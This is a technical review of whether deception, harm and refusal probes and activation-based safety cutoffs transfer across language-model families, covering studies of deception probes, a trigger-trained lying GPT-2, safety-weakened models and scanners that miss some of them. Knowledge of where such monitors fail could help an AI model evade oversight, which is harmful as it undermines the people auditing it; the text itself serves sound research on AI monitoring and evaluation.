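*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, in all six ordered pairs. It used 12,800 unlabelled Wikipedia texts to fit each map and another 3,200 to choose *ρ*. The map from Gemma to Llama has about 15.7 million entries, with 3,840 weights for each of Llama's coordinates. Fewer than 3,840 texts would not be enough to determine those weights without the penalty.

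The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe, but only 65% to 79% of its separation. This is because AUROC changes little near its maximum, even when separation changes a lot. For example, a fall in AUROC from 0.97 to 0.90 keeps 85% of the above-chance AUROC, but separation drops from 2.7 to 1.8. The model would then meet a separation threshold of 2 with its own probe but not with the carried one.

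A fitted map also tends to pull scores towards the average, because least-squares predictions vary less than the values they predict. If a map explains half the variation in a score, its predictions lie on average half as far from the mean as the true scores. Suppose neutral texts average 0 in Llama and a harmful request scores 4. With such a map, the score predicted from Gemma's activation would be about 2, so a cutoff of 3 would flag the request in Llama but not in Gemma. The AUROC would not reveal this shrinkage, because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. The maps between these three models explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on new neutral texts, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment. The share explained for a particular probe's scores may be higher or lower.

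A stricter map, the orthogonal Procrustes map, can only rotate or reflect the activations. It performed about as well for 10 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept, but worse for the two sentiment probes carried into Gemma. It preserves the activations' lengths, except for directions it has to drop when the receiving space is narrower, so it avoids the shrinkage but doesn't correct the several-hundredfold difference in scale between Llama and Gemma. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits such a map on one set of concepts and tests it by steering models towards concepts left out of the fit.

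### Stitching and steering

Predicting a model's activation doesn't guarantee that the model can use the prediction. Model stitching tests this by running one model's early layers, mapping their output to another model's activations, and running the second model's later layers on the result. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched smaller models to larger ones from the same family in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the stitched model's next-token prediction loss was 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07. From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, it was 3.28, clearly worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36).

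A probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model worked about as well on activations mapped from the 160-million-parameter model as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering transferred less consistently. Vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others.

Other work also uses small models to steer larger ones. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) transfers steering vectors with a learned affine map. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map on the vectors that turn a final activation into scores for each token, so the fit requires no activations. Steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 mostly affected the 8B version in similar ways to its own steering vectors.

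Steering vectors lost more of their effectiveness than probes did when carried between model families. After transfer through the affine maps described above, a vector computed as the mean difference between two classes had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own vector. The maps fit the relevant texts poorly, which may explain part of the loss.

### Rift and relative representations

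Relative representations do not require fitting a matrix. The auditor chooses a fixed set of anchor inputs and replaces each activation with its cosine similarities to the anchors' activations. With 48 anchors, every activation becomes a list of 48 numbers, whatever the model's width. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations does not change these numbers.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used this method to carry a deception probe between Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B. Each model answered questions about 24 facts, both honestly and under a roleplay instruction to lie. Nyoma took activations from about two thirds of the way through each model, computed their similarities to 48 neutral prompts, and standardized the results within each model. A probe trained on one model reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.98 on the other two, with a mean of 0.933. The mean was 0.821 when the instruction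 also changed, from roleplay to a bluffing game or the reverse.

The prompts that asked for lies were longer, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match. Probes transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2 still had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer failed or reversed in the pairs involving Phi-3. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to near 0, so the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. The cause is unclear because Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the filler. The best-controlled evidence of transfer across families therefore comes from one pair of small models. Transfer across languages still worked after the prompt lengths were matched. A probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 on Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German ones, but that test used only Qwen and questions about capital cities.

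Nyoma does not report applying one model's threshold to another. Standardizing each model separately would make a shared threshold hard to interpret, because a standardized score depends on the mix of examples in the set. Suppose honest answers have a similarity of 0 to an anchor and lies have a similarity of 1. If half the answers are lies, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a lie gets a standardized score of 1. If one answer in ten is a lie, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the same lie gets a score of 3.

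*Rift* also proposes residual rank, a metric that needs no matching between models. Singular values measure how far a model's activations extend along different directions, and residual rank is the share of them that remains after removing the eight largest. In every model tested, lies scored higher than honest answers to the same question, but the scores varied between models. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.198 when honest, 0.227 when mistaken and 0.279 when lying. Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 0.227 when lying, the same as the 7B model when mistaken. A version of GPT-2 medium that Nyoma had trained to lie in response to a trigger averaged 0.178 when lying, which is lower than Qwen2.5 7B's average when honest. A cutoff of 0.21 would miss the typical lie in GPT-2 and flag the typical mistake in Qwen2.5 7B.

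### Deception probes under pressure

A probe can only carry a concept to another model if it has captured that concept in the first place. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested this in four sizes of Gemma 3, training separate probes for each. The examples covered three kinds of deception: false answers given on instruction, deceptive characters in roleplay, and statements that contradict the model's own estimated belief. The table gives the AUROC when the kind of deception changes but the model stays the same:

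| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Roleplay | Instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Roleplay | Contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Instructed lies | Contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |

In the 27B model, a probe for instructed lies ranked honest statements above contradicted beliefs about 85% of the time, so any rule that flags high scores would mostly flag the wrong statements. *Rift* found perfect transfer between geography, science and history, but the lies differed only in topic and used the same roleplay template.

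Kumar's probes may also have detected the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. In 29% to 41% of the supposed lies that the model was told to tell, it may have given the correct answer anyway. At the two model sizes where Kumar separated out these cases, the probes detected them as well as they detected the real lies.

The choice of layer is another difficulty for a common rule. The best layer for instructed lies was 31% of the way through the 1B model, 97% through the 4B, 48% through the 12B and 44% through the 27B, but the uncertainty was so wide that almost any layer could have been best. The choice of layer also complicates Kumar's explanation of why probes fail when a model writes in an unusual style, such as a pirate's or a poet's. At layer 27 of the largest model, AUROC averaged 0.49 over eight styles. Kumar attributes this to narrow training data, since a probe trained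 on four of the styles reached 0.98 on the other four. But that experiment used layer 34, where even a probe trained without the extra styles averaged 0.92, so most of the improvement came with the change of layer.

Findings about how a model works can also fail to carry over. In a 2026 audit of two audio models that detect fake speech, only three of nine findings held in both, although the models shared a back-end design and a labelled training set. Three findings reversed, one held only under some conditions, and two had no counterpart. For example, it makes no sense to ask which sound frequencies carry the evidence in a model without a frequency axis. Two models are too few to estimate how often findings transfer.

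### One interface for many models

Training a separate map for each ordered pair of models becomes impractical as the number of models grows, since ten models form 90 such pairs. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connected each model to a common space with its own encoder and decoder. They trained the space on four models from different families, froze it, and then attached a fifth, OLMo 2 7B, using up to 100,000 unlabeled text positions.

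Probes trained on the four original models worked on OLMo without retraining, with an average AUROC of 0.959 over nine concepts, compared with 0.966 on the original models. On OLMo, the AUROC was 0.970 for refusal but only 0.853 for bias. A classifier that picked which of the nine concepts a text was about was right 95.4% of the time on OLMo. This is stronger evidence than AUROC alone, because the classifier's decisions carried over as well as its rankings. But the classifier compares nine scores for the same text, so a shift that raised all of them equally would not change its choice, though it could push harmless texts over a fixed cutoff on a single harm score.

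Kim and colleagues had also excluded models that were hard to align. They fitted a linear map from each candidate to Llama 3.2 3B and tested whether a text's mapped activation could identify the same text among 4,096. This worked at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% of the time for those they rejected. A rule for every model would have to cover the rejected ones too.

### Features that recur

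To set one cutoff on a sparse autoencoder's deception feature, an auditor would need the same feature to represent deception in every model. Features often fail to recur even between autoencoders trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features appeared in both autoencoders. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that only 1.1% to 3.9% of features had a unique match with a cosine of at least 0.7.

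Training one dictionary for several models avoids this source of disagreement. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *SharedSAE* for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all use the same list of features. Of the 128 strongest features in each model for the same piece of text, about 59 were common to all four. A typical feature's strength had a correlation of 0.785 between models.

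The training rewarded this agreement, so a better test is to add a new model after freezing the dictionary. When Qwen3.5 2B was added this way, the typical correlation was 0.784, and the shared dictionary explained 97% as much of the variance in its activations as a dictionary trained for it alone. Qwen3.5 2B uses linear attention in three of every four blocks and full attention in the fourth, so the shared features extend beyond standard transformers. A pure state-space model would be a harder test because it has no full attention.

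A correlation would be the same if one model's feature strengths were ten times larger, so these results don't show that the models share a common unit. To translate between models, Ognev and colleagues rescale the strengths, either by comparing the two models on each piece of text or by using one learned factor per model. Features with the same meaning can also affect the output differently. Scores for these effects had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models.

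Some features in one model may have no counterpart in another. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a crosscoder, a shared dictionary for comparing models, on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They reserved parts of it for features found in only one model. Using the shared part, they transferred a steering vector for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, with similar effects on behaviour. The reserved parts included a feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. A model without a given feature would score zero on it, which could mean either that the model lacks the tendency or that it represents the tendency differently.

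### Shared structure or separate calibration

The affine maps are good evidence that the models share structure, because the texts used to fit the maps had no labels for truth or sentiment. If the models had represented these concepts in unrelated ways, probes carried from one model to another would have performed near chance.

Some of this transfer may come from the wording of the requests, as with the agreement between language models on image descriptions. Tsatsos compared his probes with a classifier that saw only the text. On requests in which alarming words appeared in both classes, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 and the probes 0.88 to 0.93. On requests from another source, the classifier had 0.64 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84. A probe that mostly detected alarming words could transfer well between models without measuring how either model represents harm.

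Even if the concept is the right one, each method sets the zero and unit of the score by fitting something to the new model:

| Method | Fitted to each new model | What sets the zero and unit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | A matrix and an offset | The closest match to the reference model's activations |
| Relative representations | A mean and standard deviation for each anchor | The new model's own examples |
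| Common interface | Normalization, an encoder and a decoder | The new model's activations on ordinary text, then a match to the other models |
| Shared dictionary | An encoder, a decoder and offsets | A match to the other models' features, with a scale factor for translation |

This fitting can hide the difference an auditor wants to measure. In the equation *x* = *a* + *b*·*q*, suppose two models have the same *a* and *b*, but model B has half as much of the property *q* as model A on every text. A linear map from B to A then doubles B's difference from the zero point, which gives both models the same carried scores. The same thing would happen if *q* were equal in both models and B used a unit twice as large. The auditor can't tell from the carried scores whether B is less sensitive or uses a different scale, because the fitting treats both models as responding equally to the texts.

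Fitting the map on neutral text makes it less likely to hide a real difference between the models. If B differs from A only on harmful requests, a map fitted on encyclopedia sentences won't correct for that difference, so it can still show up in the scores. But a poor fit on harmful requests could produce the same gap in scores. To tell the two apart, an auditor could carry probes for harmless concepts, such as sentiment, through the same map and check whether their scores fall by a similar amount.

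Carrying a probe over can also take more data than training a new one. Tsatsos trained his probes on 450 labelled prompts, while each affine map needed thousands of texts run through both models. If an auditor can run labelled prompts through the new model, training a new probe is often simpler. Carrying one over is more useful when there are no verified examples from the new model, for instance because nobody has yet caught it lying. The auditor could then rank the model's answers by probe score and investigate the highest, but would still need scores from its ordinary answers to set an alarm threshold.

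## Trying one fixed cutoff on several model families

An auditor can find a new direction in each model, rather than reuse a probe from another model, and require every model to reach the same score. Researchers have tried this, or something close to it, on several sets of open models, most with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### A scanner with one pass mark

Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) announced the activation scanner that Messenger developed at Google Cloud and suggests using it as an automatic gate to block unsafe models before deployment. The scanner calculates separation scores for three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override a model's instructions, and requests that a model should refuse. For each concept, it uses 16 pairs of prompts, tries layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model, and keeps the highest score. A model passes if the lowest of its three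 concept scores is above 3.5, gets a warning if that score is from 2.0 to 3.5, and is rated critical if it is below 2.0.

Messenger tested 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven were chat models as their developers released them, two were base models, and five were altered versions with weakened safety behaviour. Each model also received 20 harmful requests. An answer counted as a refusal if a typical refusal phrase appeared in its first 250 characters, and partial answers apparently counted as half. The table gives the results for the harmful-content score:

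| Model | Score | 95% interval | Result | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.37 | 3.64–7.95 | Pass | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | Pass | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.94 | 2.79–6.50 | Pass | 38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.80 | 2.87–8.01 | Pass | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | Pass | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.55 | 3.23–6.70 | Pass | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | Critical | 95% |
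| Llama 3.1 8B, weakened (A) | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | Warning | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weakened (B) | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | Pass | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weakened (C) | 1.38 | 0.46–2.39 | Critical | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B, weakened | 1.32 | 1.22–4.08 | Critical | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, weakened | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | Pass | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | Critical | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.48 | 0.52–1.63 | Critical | 88% |

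Low scores were a good warning sign. All six models that scored below 3.5, including Mistral 7B, an ordinary chat model, complied with at least 75% of the harmful requests. The tool's documentation page, PyPI's *AMS*, says that a pass mark of 3.5 ensures that all instruction-tuned models pass. This held for all four chat models in the first version of the paper, *AMS* (2026), which covered only Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Mistral is an exception, but its compliance suggests that the scanner was right to flag it.

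High scores were less informative, since four of the eight models above 3.5 complied with more than half of the requests.

A low score also doesn't mean that a model cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests worked about as well on base models as on the chat models derived from them, which conflicts with Messenger's conclusion that models without safety training never learned to represent the two separately. Scores as low as 0.48 also suggest that chance inflates these scores by less than the worst case calculated earlier, at least in the base models.

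### How stable the pass mark is

Messenger first set the cutoffs at midpoints between groups of models in the same 14-model set, so results on that set could not show how well the cutoffs work on new models. In a fairer leave-one-out test, Messenger set the cutoffs on 13 models, classified the remaining one, and repeated this for each model. The predicted category matched the model's label in 10 of 14 cases (71%).

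The pass mark ranged from 2.97 to 4.55 depending on which model was left out. This range includes the scores of weakened Llama A (3.33), the weakened Gemma (4.54) and the ordinary Llama 3.2 1B (4.55). So whether such models pass can depend on which other models the auditor used for calibration.

Two of the four errors may be mistakes in the labels. Mistral was labeled a pass and weakened Llama A a warning, but the test rated both as critical, and both complied with more than 90% of the harmful requests. The other two errors were weakened models that passed. Fourteen models are also too few to estimate accuracy well. Even if the results were independent, 10 correct out of 14 would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 42% to 92%.

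The 71% is also weak evidence about transfer between families, because nine of the 14 models derive from Llama. When one of these is left out, the other eight still help to set its cutoff. To test whether a cutoff works on a new family, an auditor should leave out a whole family at a time.

To measure how much the scores depend on the choice of prompts, Messenger drew 1,000 new sets of 16 pairs from the original pairs, allowing repeats. This gave one interval for each of the 14 models on each of three concepts. The 42 intervals had a median width of 3.36, almost as large as the pass mark of 3.5. Twenty-six of them included the pass mark, so a different sample of prompts could have changed those results.

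Messenger advises against using a single score as a hard gate and suggests using the lower end of the interval instead. On the harmful-content score, only Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B would then pass. This rule correctly fails the two weakened models that passed before. But it also fails Gemma 2 9B, which complied with 5% of the harmful requests, and passes Llama 3.1 8B, which complied with 57%.

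Even the lower end may be too high. Messenger notes that Llama 3.2 3B scores above its interval, and attributes this to upward bias in the original estimate. But that bias doesn't explain why both base models score below their intervals. One possible explanation is that drawing pairs with repeats leaves fewer distinct pairs, which tends to raise the score if the scanner recomputes the direction each time.

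The pass mark also depends on how the auditor chooses the layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 base models and found that their directions turn sharply around the layers where separation peaks. The average cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of such a region was only 0.285, while estimation noise alone would have left it at about 0.97. The highest-scoring layer may therefore represent the concept at different stages in different models.

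Henry's separation score also has a different unit, because it divides the distance between the groups by their total spread in all directions, not just along the concept direction. If two groups are 4 apart and have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, Messenger's formula gives 4 and Henry's gives 4/√100 = 0.4. A rule that requires "a separation of 3.5" therefore needs to specify the formula.

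### Similar scores with different behaviour

Across the 14 models, the harmful-content score had a correlation of −0.546 with compliance. Higher-scoring models tended to comply less, but the score accounted for only about 30% of the variation. The rank correlation was −0.42, which could be due to chance with so few models.

Most of this relationship comes from the difference between very low scores and the rest. Among the six unaltered chat models that passed, the correlation calculated from the table is 0.04. The score therefore helps identify some models with weak safety behaviour, but it doesn't show which passing models are safer.

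Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.67 and complied with 57% of the harmful requests, while Gemma 2 9B scored 4.66 and complied with 5%. Llama 3.1 8B therefore meets any minimum score that Gemma 2 9B meets. Raising the minimum doesn't help, because it would have to be at least 5.45 to exclude both weakened models that passed. Only Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B would still pass, and they complied with 30% and 57% of the requests.

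The compliance rates are rough because each model received only 20 requests and phrase matching can mistake a polite redirection for compliance. The difference between 5% and 57% is too large for sample size alone to explain, but phrase matching could account for some of it if one family's refusals use the listed phrases less often than another's.

### Comparing a model with its own baseline

The scanner's second check compares a model with a trusted copy of the model it is supposed to be. In Messenger's paper, a model passes only if its concept direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the trusted copy's direction and its separation score differs from the copy's by less than 20%. Weakened Llama A failed both conditions, with a cosine similarity of 0.55 and a 41% drop in its score.

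The weakened Gemma is harder to flag because its scores across the layers were almost the same as the original's. At the layer where both scored lowest, the weakened version scored 3.12 and the original 3.21, so a cutoff that flagged the weakened model would almost certainly flag the original too.

Messenger counts the weakened Gemma as caught by the second check because its direction had changed too much at most layers. But at the layer where Gemma's separation was highest, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation score had dropped by 15%, both within the limits, so the scanner would miss this model if it checked only that layer. The documentation sets the cosine limit at 0.7 instead of 0.8. The cosine didn't fall below 0.70 at any layer, so the model would pass that limit at almost every layer.

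Neither check detects weakened Llama B. It scored 5.45, compared with 5.67 for the original, and its concept direction was largely unchanged. Its score stayed above 4.0 at every layer from 20% to 90% of the way through the model, but it complied with 97% of the harmful requests. Messenger concludes that the scanner cannot detect this kind of change and recommends testing the behaviour of every model that passes.

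Comparing a model with its own baseline avoids the need for a unit common to all models. For instance, storing Llama 3.1 8B's weights in four bits lowered its score only from 5.67 to 5.42. But the check needs a trusted baseline for each model, and it shows only whether the model has changed, not whether the baseline was safe. The original Llama 3.1 8B complied with 57% of the harmful requests.

### A score that uses only ranks

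In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the unit altogether. Before a model starts its reply, their method, JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition), looks for words about danger that the model is disposed to use.

An activation from a middle layer isn't yet in the form from which the model chooses words. A tool called the Jacobian lens converts it. The researchers measure how small changes in the activation at layer *l* affect the final activation, and average the results over 100 ordinary texts to get a matrix *J*<sub>l</sub>. For a new activation *h*, the lens then gives

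word probabilities = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> · norm(*J*<sub>l</sub> *h*))

Here norm is the model's final normalization, *W*<sub>U</sub> is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for each token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The calculation has four steps:

1. At the last token before the reply, take the 100 most probable tokens at each layer.
2. Count how many are on a fixed list of 170 safety words, such as "illegal", "dangerous" and "cannot", in several languages.
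3. Add the counts from all layers to get one total for the request.
4. Calculate the AUROC of these totals for 313 dangerous requests against 320 harmless ones that sound alarming.

The last step matters because the totals aren't comparable across models. Dangerous requests averaged a total of 525 in Gemma 2 9B and 220 in Qwen3 1.7B, so a cutoff of 300 would flag a typical dangerous request in Gemma but not in Qwen. A model with more layers or more matching words doesn't automatically get a higher AUROC.

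Prosvirnin and colleagues tested six models. The harm rate in this table is the share of answers to dangerous requests that a separate grading model scored at 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | AUROC | Harm rate | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 6.7% | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5% | 0% | 0.3% |
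| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% | 95.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 4.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% | 38.3% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, weakened | 0.593 | 90.4% | 0% | 0.9% |

Any cutoff on this score from 0.60 to 0.89 would fail the weakened model and pass the other five. But the weakened model is a version of Qwen, and the study includes no weakened Gemma, so we don't know whether the same cutoff would work in both families. One reason to doubt it is that Messenger's weakened Gemma kept almost the same separation as the original.

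The top four models' AUROC scores differ by only 0.006. Qwen3 8B scored slightly higher than Gemma 2 9B but had three times its harm rate. A stricter cutoff of 0.9 would fail Qwen3 1.7B, which had a harm rate of 20.4%, but pass the model with extra safety training, which had a harm rate of 34.5%.

That 34.5% is probably too high. The developers trained this model to avoid blunt refusals, so it tends to say that a request is illegal and then offer something safer. The program that counted refusals missed all of these answers, and the grading model may have mistaken the longer replies for harmful help. According to the developers' *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the extra training raised the model's safety score from about 60 to over 97 under a different grader. The two evaluations therefore conflict on whether the training made the model safer. Prosvirnin and colleagues also blame the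 grading in their discussion, but in their conclusion they still describe the model as recognizing danger but disclosing harmful information.

### Why recognition and refusal differ

Gemma refused 14.7% of the harmless requests and Qwen3 8B refused 4.1%, which suggests that Gemma refuses more readily. The two models could be equally good at detecting danger but differ in how much evidence triggers a refusal.

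To estimate how much this could matter, suppose the internal scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves with equal spread, and the model refuses whenever the score exceeds a fixed point. An AUROC of 0.975 then means that the average scores for the two groups are 2.77 standard deviations apart. To refuse 14.7% of harmless requests, Gemma's refusal point must lie 1.05 standard deviations above the harmless average. Gemma would then refuse 96% of harmful requests, which is what the researchers observed.

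For Qwen3 8B, the averages are 2.88 standard deviations apart and the refusal point is 1.74 above the harmless average. The calculation predicts a refusal rate of 87% on the dangerous requests, but the observed rate was 75%. A different refusal point can therefore explain somewhat less than half of the 20-point gap between the two models. The rest might come from softer refusals that the program missed, or from a looser link between what Qwen recognizes and what it does. Either way, a minimum AUROC cannot guarantee a maximum harm rate, because AUROC does not measure where a model starts refusing.

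JADR also counts words that suggest compliance, such as "sure", "guide" and "provide". These words were more common on dangerous requests in Gemma (AUROC 0.662) and on harmless ones in Qwen3 8B (0.242). Yet Gemma refused almost all of the dangerous requests, and Prosvirnin and colleagues think its polite refusals use some of the same words. The compliance score therefore measures different things in the two models, and using ranks doesn't correct for that.

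The safety score could have a similar weakness in new models, because its word list contains only forms that appeared in the six models tested and cannot properly count expressions that a tokenizer splits into several tokens. Prosvirnin and colleagues say their results do not justify a universal cutoff. They suggest setting the minimum against an approved reference model and using JADR mainly to check whether a model has deteriorated. For example, storing the weights in eight bits changed the AUROC by at most 0.011 across the six models, while four-bit storage lowered it by 0.041 in Qwen3 1.7B.

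### A cutoff for reasoning traces

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for a fixed cutoff. The study tested nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems to see whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it.

The metric starts from the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and output matrix directly to an activation from an earlier layer. This gives a probability for the correct answer at each step of the reasoning. If the probability is above 0.3, the model counts as committed to the answer. The agreement score is the share of steps at which the model is committed and the answer has appeared in the text, or neither is true. If a model becomes committed at step 3 of 10 and writes the answer at step 7, steps 1, 2 and 7 to 10 count as agreement, so the score is 0.6.

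A probability is a more promising basis for a common cutoff than a distance between activations. It always runs from 0 to 1, and rotating the residual stream doesn't change it. At the last layer, it is the probability the model gives to the next token, but its meaning at earlier layers isn't guaranteed because the output matrix was trained only on final-layer activations.

Li and colleagues varied the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.5 for eight of the models. The average agreement score stayed between 0.5555 and 0.5578, and the ranking of the models didn't change. But in the main results, the same eight models average about 0.63 at a cutoff of 0.3, which suggests the two analyses used different data or settings.

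This stability shows that few probabilities fall between 0.1 and 0.5, but it doesn't show that 0.3 means the same thing in every model. Suppose the probability in the ten-step example jumps from 0.05 to 0.8 at step 3. The agreement score is then 0.6 at every cutoff from 0.1 to 0.5. In a second model, the logit lens never detects the answer, and the probability stays below 0.1 at every step. If this model also writes the answer at step 7, the metric matches the text at steps 1 to 6, and the score is again 0.6 at every cutoff. Both models have the same stable score, although the metric works in only one of them.

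Li and colleagues' 3.4% figure for differences between families comes from another test. They sorted mismatches between the metric and the text into five overlapping categories, each with its own detection rule. They then compared two groups of models. One contained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B, and the other contained six models built on Qwen2.5. The share of any category differed by at most 3.4% between the groups, and by at most 3.48% when they changed the detection thresholds by up to half.

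Combining the models into two groups hides much larger differences between individual models. In the most common category of mismatch, the text continues after the probability has stopped changing. These steps made up 37.4% of mismatches in one model and 75.4% in another. Even two 32-billion-parameter models with the same architecture differed by 20 percentage points. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in how the models reason, but similar group averages don't show that one threshold detects the same behaviour in every model.

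The categories did not work for Gemma 3 27B. Three of the detectors never reached their thresholds, and all 5,880 mismatches fell into the most common category. Li and colleagues attribute this to soft-capping, which limits the scores a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. They left Gemma 3 27B out of the cutoff test.

This explanation is doubtful. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a soft cap that replaces each final score *z* with 30 · tanh(*z*/30), but the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Gemma 3 replaced soft-capping with another method. Such a cap would also still allow high probabilities. It would reduce scores of 40 and 20 to about 26.1 and 17.5, which would leave the first token more than 5,000 times as likely as the second. Whatever the cause, an auditor who applied the usual thresholds to Gemma 3 27B would have reported a striking pattern of reasoning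 that was an artifact of the detectors.

The thresholds did work on a smaller related model, Gemma 3 12B, which Li and colleagues had kept out of the main study. All the detectors responded, and the most common category made up 58.1% of mismatches, almost the same as the overall 58.0%. The agreement scores were less consistent. On a set of planning problems called ProsQA, Gemma 3 12B scored 0.926, while the nine main models scored between 0.044 and 0.365. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, four of the nine models scored about 0.9 and the other five between 0.13 and 0.25. This split may mean that the logit lens works differently in the two groups, perhaps because of how the models write their answers.

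### Other shared cutoffs

The clearest success comes from a different task. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) tests a trigger that estimates the probability that a user needs help. The researchers chose a cutoff on four language models and applied it to a fifth, rotating through all five. On average, the shared cutoff scored only 0.4 points below the fifth model's best cutoff on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms. The exact cutoff mattered little, with average F1 staying between 70.4 and 73.1 for cutoffs from 0.4 to 0.6, which may partly explain the small loss. It may also have helped that the researchers trained the trigger to estimate a probability and used the same events for every model. The result is therefore stronger evidence for sharing a cutoff on a trained probability than on a raw activation score.

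A shared cutoff might also have come close in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), which looks for messages with an unusually large effect on a group conversation. The score measures what happens when a message is deleted, relative to values from the same conversation. The researchers set separate cutoffs for a Llama and a Qwen model, aiming to flag about one harmless conversation in 20:

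| Messages in the conversation | Llama cutoff | Qwen cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.04 | 5.75 |
| 30 | 9.29 | 10.80 |
| 50 | 11.76 | 12.18 |

The two models' cutoffs differ by 4% to 16%, but both roughly double when a conversation goes from 10 to 50 messages, so a rule would still need a different cutoff for each conversation length. Scaling the score within each conversation may have removed much of the difference between the models. With only two models, the similarity could also be a coincidence.

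*When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) decides when a model should reason at length using a score based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. A cutoff of 32 worked for Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but Qwen2.5 32B needed 39, and three models that tend to write long answers needed 10, 20 and 30. Small models from two families could therefore share a cutoff, but setting one cutoff per family would not have worked, because the two Qwen2.5 models needed different values.

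## Setting a separate cutoff for each model at a common error rate

A cutoff fixed in advance on an internal score rarely worked the same way in every model family. The main alternative is to fix an error rate and let the cutoff differ between models. For example, a rule could require that a harm detector flag at most 1% of harmless requests. The cutoff that meets this limit might be 3.1 in one model and 240 in another, and the two numbers don't need to be compared.

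### The quantile rule

The auditor scores a calibration set of harmless requests in each model and puts the cutoff near the top of those scores. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as

*τ* = *Q*<sub>1−α</sub>(scores of the harmless calibration requests)

Here α is the permitted false-positive rate, and the quantile *Q*<sub>1−α</sub> is the score at or below which a fraction 1 − α of the calibration requests fall. The detector flags any new request that scores above *τ*.

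With 200 harmless requests and a 1% limit on false positives, the auditor uses the second-highest score as the cutoff. The 200 scores divide the range of possible scores into 201 intervals, and a new harmless request's score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Two of the intervals lie above the cutoff, so the expected false-positive rate is 2/201, or about 1%.

The cutoff moves with the scores, so the detector flags the same requests after any change that preserves the order of a model's scores, such as shifting or rescaling them all. Setting the cutoff requires no harmful examples, which helps when an auditor is looking for behaviour that nobody has yet caught in the model. But this method can't fix a score that ranks requests badly, and it doesn't establish how many harmful requests the detector will catch.

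### Sampling error

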